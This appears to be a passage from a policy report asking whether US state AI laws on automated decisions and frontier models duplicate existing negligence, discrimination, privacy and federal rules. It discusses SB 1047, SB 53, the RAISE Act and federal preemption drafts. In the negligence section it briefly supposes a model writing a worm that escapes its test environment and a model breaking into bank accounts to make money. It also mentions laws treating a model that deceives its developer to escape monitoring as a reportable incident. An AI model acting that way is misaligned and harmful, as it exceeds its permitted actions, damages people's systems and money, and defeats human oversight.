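Nobody learned how the act would work in practice. Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement before the original took effect, according to the law firm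 Morrison Foerster (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, drops the impact assessments and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, two of the parts that older law did not contain. The main objections had been about cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, describes years of negotiation with businesses worried about significant costs and burdens. Cost can be a good reason to drop a duty, but it does not show that another law already imposed that duty.

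The new act relies on existing civil rights law to address discrimination itself, and makes that law easier to apply to software. It states that developers as well as deployers may be liable under state anti-discrimination laws, divides fault between them, and voids contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended or marketed. These provisions resemble what Chamber of Progress had asked for, although legislators put them in the consumer protection code instead of amending the three statutes.

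The act adds duties that discrimination law lacks. Deployers must tell people that they use automated decision-making technology. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to describe the software's role, and they must offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice, so the duties can be enforced through consumer law. Legislators still had to write those duties, because a lender that uses a scoring program without saying so has not necessarily deceived anyone.

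Several clauses deal directly with duplication, and they differ in strength:

- A lender that already sends a notice under federal credit law need not send a "separate or duplicative notice", but only if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires. The clause saves a letter and leaves the content of the duty intact.
- A school may use the notices and appeal procedures it set up under the federal student-records law, provided that parents or students can ask for corrections and reconsideration.
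- An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms in insurance counts as compliant in its insurance business. Legislators separately let the insurance commissioner write rules on notices to consumers.
- Medical devices under federal oversight are exempt from the notice and review duties, whether or not federal law requires anything similar.

The lender's clause removes actual duplication, but the exemption for medical devices is based on the assumption that duplication exists. A federal reviewer may examine whether a device is safe and effective without requiring a hospital to tell a patient that software influenced a decision about her care.

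The state may do little to enforce the new act. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general alone enforces the notice and review duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. If opponents of a future Colorado bill cite this act as existing law that covers the field, legislators should ask how many cases the attorney general has brought under it. The act requires annual reports on its enforcement from January 2028.

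Now that the act is in place, the objections have become more specific. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that some of the attorney general's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily from analogous federal and state frameworks". The Chamber asked for rules that work with companies' existing compliance systems. This claim is about forms and definitions, so officials can check it rule by rule and fix any unnecessary differences without giving up the act's protections.

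### California's two bills on automated bosses

California had more existing law. In 2025 two state bodies finished rules on automated decisions. The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of testing, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but they do not require employers to test. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules give people notice before a business uses automated technology for a significant decision, access to information about how the business used it, and in some cases a right to opt out. Businesses must comply with these requirements from 1 January 2027.

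Legislators nevertheless passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He objected mainly that it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted useful practices, such as relying mainly on customer ratings. According to Rubin, a lawyer at the firm Mintz, Newsom also wrote that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules "partially covered" some of the uses in the bill. The law firm Fisher Phillips summarized him as calling the bill "duplicative of existing regulation", but his narrower claim of partial coverage was more accurate.

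The legislature tried again with Senate Bill 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The table compares the main duties in both bills with the two sets of rules.

| Duty on employers | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (law) | Civil Rights Council rules | Privacy agency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use software that discriminates unlawfully | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
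| Give notice before using the software | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Let workers learn what data a decision relied on | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, on request |
| Give written notice after software-led discipline or firing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do not discipline or fire by software alone | Yes | Yes | No | No, but workers can often opt out or appeal to a human |
| Have a human investigate when software is the main basis | Yes | Yes | No | No |

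The provision in the first row almost entirely duplicates existing law. As SB 947 stood in June 2026, it forbade employers to use a system that results in a violation of labor or civil rights law, which those laws already forbid. It added only another penalty and enforcer. The second row gives the strongest support to Newsom's objection. Under both SB 7 and the privacy rules, a large private employer would have had to notify workers before using certain tools, and the notices would have served much the same purpose.

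But the two notices would not always have gone to the same people. The privacy rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, which are for-profit companies with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million or substantial dealings in personal data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many automated systems may therefore fall outside the rules. A school district or a restaurant with 20 employees would have had to give notice only under SB 7. The rules also apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas SB 7 also covered tools that merely assist a manager. When Newsom complained about innocuous tools, he was partly objecting that the bill went further than existing law.

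Timing also weakened the objection. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, employers had more than 14 months before they had to honour the privacy rights he was relying on. Those rules protected nobody in the meantime, though it was reasonable to see how they worked before adding to them.

The bills added most in the last two rows, because much of the harm they addressed has nothing to do with discrimination. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company whose cameras marked its delivery drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers a bonus. Discrimination law does not help if the cameras make the same mistake about men and women of every race. Most private employment in California is also at will, so an employer can generally dismiss someone for a mistaken reason as long as it is not an illegal one. Under SB 947, an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or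 fire someone must first have a person investigate, and may not use the software's output if that person cannot corroborate it. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state bans disciplining or firing people by software alone.

SB 947 also addresses the valid part of the 2025 objection. It drops the notice before use, the notice to job applicants and the restriction on customer ratings. Legislators removed the duty that most resembled an existing one and kept the human investigation, and the same governor signed the bill while the same privacy rules were in force. The overlap objection improved the law in this case, perhaps because it identified specific rules that people could compare with the bill.

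Some overlap remains. SB 947 excuses an employer that gives the bill's notices from "substantially similar" notice rules in other state laws, with exceptions. The June version excepted businesses subject to the state privacy act, which are the employers most likely to face both sets of rules. The practical burden may be modest, though. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would often not apply to an employer whose reviewer really investigates a dismissal, because that employer has probably not let technology replace human judgment.

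Enforcement is also stronger in California than in Virginia. California's discrimination law recognises disparate impact, and both the state's Civil Rights Department and private plaintiffs can enforce it, so more protection remained there after the federal retreat. SB 947 is weaker on enforcement than its sponsors first proposed. Legislators removed workers' right to sue under it, leaving enforcement to public prosecutors and the Labor Commissioner, whom the final text authorizes but does not require to act.

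Late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the amendments replaced "worker", which had been defined to include independent contractors, with "employee". They also removed the references to "deactivation", which is when an app stops offering work to a driver. A contractor whom an app's software cuts off therefore seems to have no protection under SB 947. The privacy agency's rules do cover decisions about independent contracting, so from January 2027 that driver may have more protection under the older rules than under the new law.

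## Did negligence law or foreign rules already cover the state frontier AI bills?

California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 dealt with disasters that no AI model had yet caused, such as a crippling cyberattack or the release of an engineered pathogen, whereas state AI bills on hiring and lending dealt with bias, an old problem. Negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care against such disasters, but it did not require them to write a safety plan, publish it or tell officials when something went wrong. European rules and federal testing agreements partly overlapped with the state's bills, but neither gave California officials the information or powers that those bills did.

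### SB 1047 and its opponents

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the main duties in SB 1047. A developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a frontier model, and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to an outside audit. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release or use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee them.

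The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made the clearest duplication claim. It called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they "would duplicate the federal efforts", but named no federal rule. Most of the letter is about the value of open-source models and the cost to small businesses.

OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter sent a day earlier to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, did list federal efforts, including safety commitments that the White House had secured from leading developers in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and several bills in Congress. The commitments were voluntary and the bills had not passed. The executive order came closest to a real counterpart to the bill because it required the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked it in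 January 2025, less than five months after the letter.

OpenAI's main argument was about who should regulate. The company wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. This is a serious argument that Congress should regulate frontier models, but Congress has not done so.

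Chamber of Progress (2024), which also opposed Colorado's act, objected to an early version of the bill without making any claim about existing law. Its letter complained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training, before anyone could know what the model would be able to do. It also argued that the state should pursue people who misuse AI instead of the companies that build it.

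Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but opponents of later bills cannot fairly cite his veto as support for the duplication claim. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He mentioned federal guidance and state risk studies then under way as evidence on which to base a future law. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

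Supporters of SB 1047 cited existing law too, arguing that developers already owed the public a duty of reasonable care, so a ban on unreasonable risks would add little to a careful company's burden. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly just required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

The supporters' argument works for the bill's ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk, which used much the same standard as negligence law. But negligence law has no counterpart to the written protocol, the shutdown capability or the audit. If those duties added little burden, it was because some developers already did similar work voluntarily.

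### What negligence law requires of a developer

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, and courts can hear such claims against AI developers without waiting for a bill to pass.

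van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain why the duty already binds frontier developers. Tort law, the wider body of law to which negligence belongs, imposes the duty on everyone by default, so nobody has to extend it to a new technology by statute. They describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable:

- Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.
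- A user tells a released model to make money, and it breaks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses the model to write a worm.

A developer might be liable without having been careless. Courts impose *strict liability*, which applies however careful the defendant was, on a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they rarely add to the list. Product liability, which is strict in some respects, may also apply, though courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical product.

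*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI development. Opponents are therefore right when they say that the law already holds developers responsible for carelessness. Whether negligence law can substitute for a frontier AI bill depends on how well it addresses the harms the bill is meant to prevent.

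### Where negligence law runs out

Causation is hard to prove even in small cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a woman whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she finds out, one company may have trained the model, another modified it and a third built the app that the thief used.

Courts may also treat a criminal's act, such as the thief's, as an *intervening cause*, which relieves the developer of liability for crimes it could not have foreseen. AI companies have warned publicly about serious misuse of their models, which would make it hard for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. Tort law also differs by state, so a developer might be liable in one state and not in another.

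Courts have also had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. A jury might have to decide which tests a company should have run before releasing a model that can find flaws in software, or how reliable its safeguards should have been. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. They expected it to grow slowly, because lawsuits can take years and most viable claims settle before judgment.

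Suits over chatbots have since begun to test the law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been careless. In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan includes *Garcia* in the first major batch of tort cases about such models, along with several other suits, two of them filed against OpenAI in California in 2025.

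*Garcia* shows that a claim against a chatbot's maker can get past a motion to dismiss, but it offers much less guidance on catastrophes. A family that sues over a chatbot knows which company ran it and may have a record of the conversations. The victims of an engineered disease might not know which company's model was used or have any record of what it said, and they would probably have to prove what an unknown criminal had learned from it.

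Limited assets, one of Shavell's reasons for favouring regulation, matter most when the possible harm is greatest. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million.

Some AI companies may be worth $500 billion on paper, but their value would probably collapse after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think enormous liability is unfair. Some harms, such as election interference, may not be injuries anyone can sue over.

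Ramakrishnan raises a more troubling problem. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence that a future plaintiff can use. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore discourage companies from studying and disclosing risks that the public depends heavily on them to discover. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best basis for liability in this field, but he concludes that liability after harm is inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse", and that duties that apply before harm occurs are urgently needed.

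Negligence law thus passes the first two parts of the six-question test for most deaths and physical damage, because it applies to the same developers and covers the same harm. It fails the remaining four. A developer that had never injured anyone could comply fully with negligence law without writing any of the documents SB 1047 required.

The two kinds of law can also strengthen each other. Courts often treat violating a safety statute or departing from industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. A law that makes developers publish their safety practices would give a jury something to compare a defendant's conduct with, which could partly make up for the lack of case law on what a careful developer does.

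### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. They took no position on any bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy to draw on.

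SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it every year. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law's threshold for such a risk is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the framework must cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

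SB 53 lets companies decide what their safety measures will be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could still comply if it wrote that it does essentially nothing about these risks. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. An Assembly committee had proposed annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them before the final vote. SB 53 contains no general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, so it overlaps with negligence law less than SB 1047 did.

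New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The duty to adopt safeguards resembled negligence law, except that New York's attorney general could have enforced it before any disaster. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. Dunne (2026) describes the resulting law as combining incident reporting with an oversight office.

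Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, update it annually, and have an independent auditor check every year whether they are complying. Dunne says no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Negligence law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to avoid injuring people | Left to negligence law | In the 2025 version | Left mainly to negligence law | Yes |
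| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have an independent audit every year | No | No | Yes | No |

These duties have their own critics. SB 53 makes large developers file quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments even if nothing has changed, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these could become bureaucratic sludge unless officials analyse them. Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that Illinois has ordered audits before anyone has built the infrastructure to conduct them credibly. Both objections may well be right, and they assume that the laws require something new.

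*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom proposed going further than SB 53, with emergency power for the state to shut AI systems down, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on AI systems' ability to improve themselves. The oversight and shutdown proposals recall the bill he vetoed in 2024. He would have little reason to propose these measures if he thought SB 53 and negligence law were enough.

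### The trade groups' letter against RAISE

Eight organisations and one policy analyst asked New York's legislative leaders in May 2025 to reject the RAISE bill. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), mentions existing law only once, briefly. The signatories recommended industry best practices, safety research and "enforcing existing laws against harmful misuse of technology" instead of the bill, but did not name any of those laws.

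A law against misuse normally applies to the person who misuses the technology. New York can prosecute a criminal who uses an AI model to write a worm, but that does not require the model's developer to do anything. The laws the signatories preferred therefore applied to different people from those the bill would have bound.

Elsewhere in the letter they described the bill as quite new, calling it a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". They objected to its audits, its reach beyond New York and the friction it would add to each model release. They also argued that developers should not be responsible for what third parties do with their models, and compared such responsibility to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road.

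The comparison with carmakers has some merit, because nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose tool, but carmakers still have to design cars with accidents in mind. If developers should not be liable when criminals misuse their models, negligence law cannot be the existing law that prevents that misuse. An opponent of a frontier bill can argue that existing liability is sufficient or that liability for misuse is unfair, but each argument undermines the other.

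The signatories got part of what they wanted, since the final act does not require audits.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI made a more specific claim in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Newsom to "avoid duplication and inconsistencies" between state rules and those of other democratic governments. Lehane named the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Lehane also named an agreement to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for national security risks.

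This letter was much better than the Chamber's one-line claim about SB 1047, because it named arrangements that anyone could compare with the bill. Lehane was also right that the Code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He added that federal testers can use sensitive information and security expertise that a state lacks. Even nomadsvagabonds, a hostile critic, partly conceded this in *The Safe Harbor Trap* and agreed that California should not run tests involving classified biological threats.

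Lehane asked California to consider developers compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" or enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) described the request in the same way on its website. The problem with both versions is that a developer would have qualified by signing, whether or not it kept its promises and whether or not those promises matched California's requirements.

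Such a clause would have left out several things that SB 53 now provides:

- *Public information.* SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks. A CAISI evaluation need not be public, and nomadsvagabonds argues that the Code treats disclosure to the public as largely optional.
- *Reports to California.* A developer might owe the European Commission a report on a serious incident, but it would owe California's emergency officials nothing.
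- *State enforcement.* California's attorney general cannot sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise to a federal agency under that agency's own terms.
- *Protection for whistleblowers.* An agreement to test a model does not stop the developer from retaliating against an employee who reports a danger.

A federal testing agreement and SB 53 therefore overlap only in part. The agreement can include testing a model for help with biological weapons, which SB 53 does not require, but it does not make the developer publish a safety plan, as SB 53 does. The case for recognizing the Code was stronger because much of the paperwork was similar. California could have let developers reuse a European document wherever it contained what the state required, as Colorado now does with some lenders' notices. OpenAI asked for considerably more than that, but changed its position in 2026.

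The states adopted a stricter kind of equivalence clause. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it then fails to follow that standard, it breaks state law. In California and New York the clause covers only incident reports, while in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits.

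This kind of clause spares a developer duplicate work but keeps the duty in place, whereas OpenAI's request would have removed the duty based on a signature alone. Lehane could reasonably criticise the states' clauses for recognising only federal standards, which means a developer gets no credit for following the European Code.

### Duplication between the states

The strongest duplication claim against the newest frontier laws is that they overlap with other states' laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in July 2025 that states with dramatically different approaches could create a patchwork of rules. At that time, RAISE would have barred the release of some models, a Michigan bill would have required outside audits, and California was focusing on transparency.

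The states that went on to enact laws took increasingly similar approaches. Dunne regards the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently deliberate set with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds disagreement on key definitions and scope, but it also covers unsuccessful bills and foreign rules.

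As the laws become more alike, the patchwork objection weakens and the duplication objection becomes stronger. People in New York and Illinois can already read a safety framework that a developer has published under California's SB 53. If another state requires the same content, its duty to publish is very close to true duplication. The extra work may be small, because one document on one website could serve all three states, but the public learns nothing new from the second and third duties unless their requirements differ.

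Incident reports are different because each state receives its own, so a developer might have to describe the same incident to three agencies on three forms. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If every state accepted a report filed there, one filing would be enough.

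The equivalence clauses, as Morrison Foerster describes them, let a state recognise federal standards but do not mention those of another state, so they do not solve this problem. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive framework, so for now the clauses mainly address duplication that may arise later. A clause that let a state accept a substantially identical filing from another state would address the existing duplication.

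There is still a reason to let more than one state enforce such a law. If California's attorney general lost interest in SB 53, New York's could continue to enforce RAISE. Landau defended this kind of independent backup. It requires separate enforcers, but they could all work from the same documents.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has begun to cite these laws to argue against new ones. In October 2026, Tomkowitz (2026) testified for the Chamber before the New York City Council on ten AI bills. He wrote that, because the state had recently enacted RAISE, the council should "assess whether the bills before it are necessary". The request is reasonable, and he did not claim that RAISE already covered the bills. But he did not match any duty in the state law with a duty in a city bill.

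By his own description, most of the bills had little to do with RAISE and dealt instead with chatbots, deceptive deepfakes, rewards for whistleblowers and individuals' right to sue. One would have required outside validation of AI systems before anyone could sell or use them in the city, which the state act does not require. The most likely overlap was in reporting AI incidents, where he asked for longer deadlines without mentioning the reports RAISE already requires.

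Tomkowitz also complained that the city's definitions were so broad that they could cover customer-service software and ordinary productivity tools, which do not pose the same risks as frontier models. That may be a good reason to narrow the bills. It also means they would bind many businesses that RAISE does not cover.

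## How has Congress used claims of overlap?

People in Washington have used the duplication claim in two ways. Some cite existing agencies to argue that AI needs no new federal regulator. Others ask Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that those laws repeat one another or break up what should be a single national rule. The two arguments are in tension because state laws have less to repeat when federal law requires less of AI developers.

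### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that lists what states may not do. Even without such a clause, courts can find a state law preempted if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has regulated the field so thoroughly that it left the states no room.

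A federal law usually doesn't override a state law just because the two overlap. If both require the same report, a company can obey both by filing it twice, so the state law normally survives unless Congress has taken over the whole field. Companies that object to duplicate state rules therefore ask Congress for a clause that expressly overrides them.

Such a clause can set a *floor*, such as the federal minimum wage, which covered employers must pay everywhere, though states may set a higher one. It can also set a *ceiling*, which forbids states to require more than federal law does. Congress can also forbid state rules without requiring anything itself, as the House tried to do in 2025.

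### The task force's question

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI that released its final report in December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The task force advised legislators to ask whether an issue is new to AI, to avoid duplicative mandates, and favoured relying on the agencies that already regulate each sector.

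This advice was an argument against proposals for a new regulator. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models. Under the task force's approach, medical regulators would oversee AI in medical devices and bank regulators would oversee AI in lending. Congress would have to show what those agencies could not regulate before it created a new one.

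An old problem can still need a new legal duty, so asking whether a problem is new is a sensible start but not enough. Theft of trade secrets, for example, is an old crime, but the law against it does not require a developer to tell anyone what a stolen frontier model can do. Sector regulators may also never deal with the company that trained the model.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have spared laws of general application, such as negligence and discrimination law, which treat AI like anything else. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI,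 writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the other state laws with "essentially nothing".

The exemption made the moratorium easier to defend, because if general laws already dealt with harmful AI, states would lose little by giving up their AI-specific laws.

More than 100 consumer, labour and civil rights groups, including the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), disputed this in a letter to Congress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They argued that the moratorium would often make it "virtually impossible" to get the transparency that state regulators need to enforce even general laws. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general, who enforce many of those laws, also wrote to Congress that month to oppose the moratorium.

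The groups had a good point, though "virtually impossible" was too strong. Suppose a health insurer's software wrongly refuses claims from disabled patients more often than from others. A state attorney general who suspects this can demand the insurer's records. But if no law makes the insurer test the software or tell patients about it, there may be no test results to hand over, and patients may not know enough to complain.

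The letter was weaker where it called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". It warned that states could no longer bring enforcement actions that their attorneys general had shown interest in pursuing. Yet one of its examples was Massachusetts guidance on how consumer protection and other existing laws apply to AI, and the moratorium would have left such laws in force.

Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. Senators could oppose it for many reasons, including a general dislike of overriding states, so the vote does not show whether they accepted the duplication claim.

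### One report or fifty

When the Senate voted on the moratorium, no federal statute required frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report dangerous incidents involving their models, so state rules imposing those duties would not have duplicated federal law. No governor had yet signed any of the three state frontier laws. For frontier models, the moratorium would have kept states from filling a gap in federal law.

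However, fifty similar state rules can duplicate one another. Suppose every state requires the same incident report, and each filing costs a developer $20,000 in legal work. Reporting one incident then costs $1 million. Replacing all fifty reports with a single national one that every state could read would save the developer $980,000, and officials would still learn what happened. Abolishing the national report as well would save only another $20,000, and officials would no longer be told about the incident.

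In this example, duplication justifies removing 98% of the cost. Removing the rest requires a separate argument that the report is not worth having. Bullock uses the term "one-to-one preemption" for a federal law that overrides state duties on a subject only where it replaces them with equivalent federal duties. This is the kind of preemption that the duplication claim can support.

### The White House asks Congress to act

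On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. There was no such federal standard at the time for state reporting requirements to duplicate.

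The order also called for a legislative proposal. The White House's 2026 recommendations asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning for AI infrastructure and over their own use of AI.

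The White House went further on the development of AI models, saying that states should not regulate it at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This argument is about who should write the rules and does not depend on duplication. People can believe that California should not set terms for models sold across the country even if no other government has set any. But the argument also gives Congress a reason to write some rules itself.

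### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not from regulating its use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the bill, with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

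Two days earlier, OpenAI had proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, a plan it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The plan asked for much more than the signature-based exemption OpenAI had sought from California in 2025, because it would have imposed binding federal duties on developers.

The draft did contain real federal duties. Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the draft with the state laws and found the rules on frameworks and on reports about new models closely aligned. Other parts left gaps:

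- *Small developers.* The state laws cover any company that trains a frontier model. The draft covered only those with revenue above $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have owed no federal reports.
- *Deadlines.* Developers would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, as in California. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.
- *Deceptive models.* The state laws count certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring as reportable incidents. The draft left these out.

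The override also covered more than frontier safety. Trahan's office said the override would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. None of the federal reports listed by the Future of Privacy Forum includes a summary of training data.

Bullock expects courts would have read the clause even more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Although the ban applied to sales, the court reasoned that it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law about selling a chatbot could be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train the model.

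Bullock thinks that, on that reading, the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules on the same subject. This may overstate the effect on Colorado's act, since the draft's exception for activities after deployment would presumably have preserved the notices that lenders and employers must give people they reject. The Future of Privacy Forum was less certain where courts would draw the line, because many state laws regulate development and use together.

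The draft would also have blocked future state laws. Bullock considers this its most important defect, because states will probably want stronger rules as models improve. Legislators cannot know whether a state law passed in 2028 will duplicate a federal one, so the duplication claim does not justify blocking it in advance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national rule "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a standard the June draft did not meet.

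### When state laws make a federal bill look redundant

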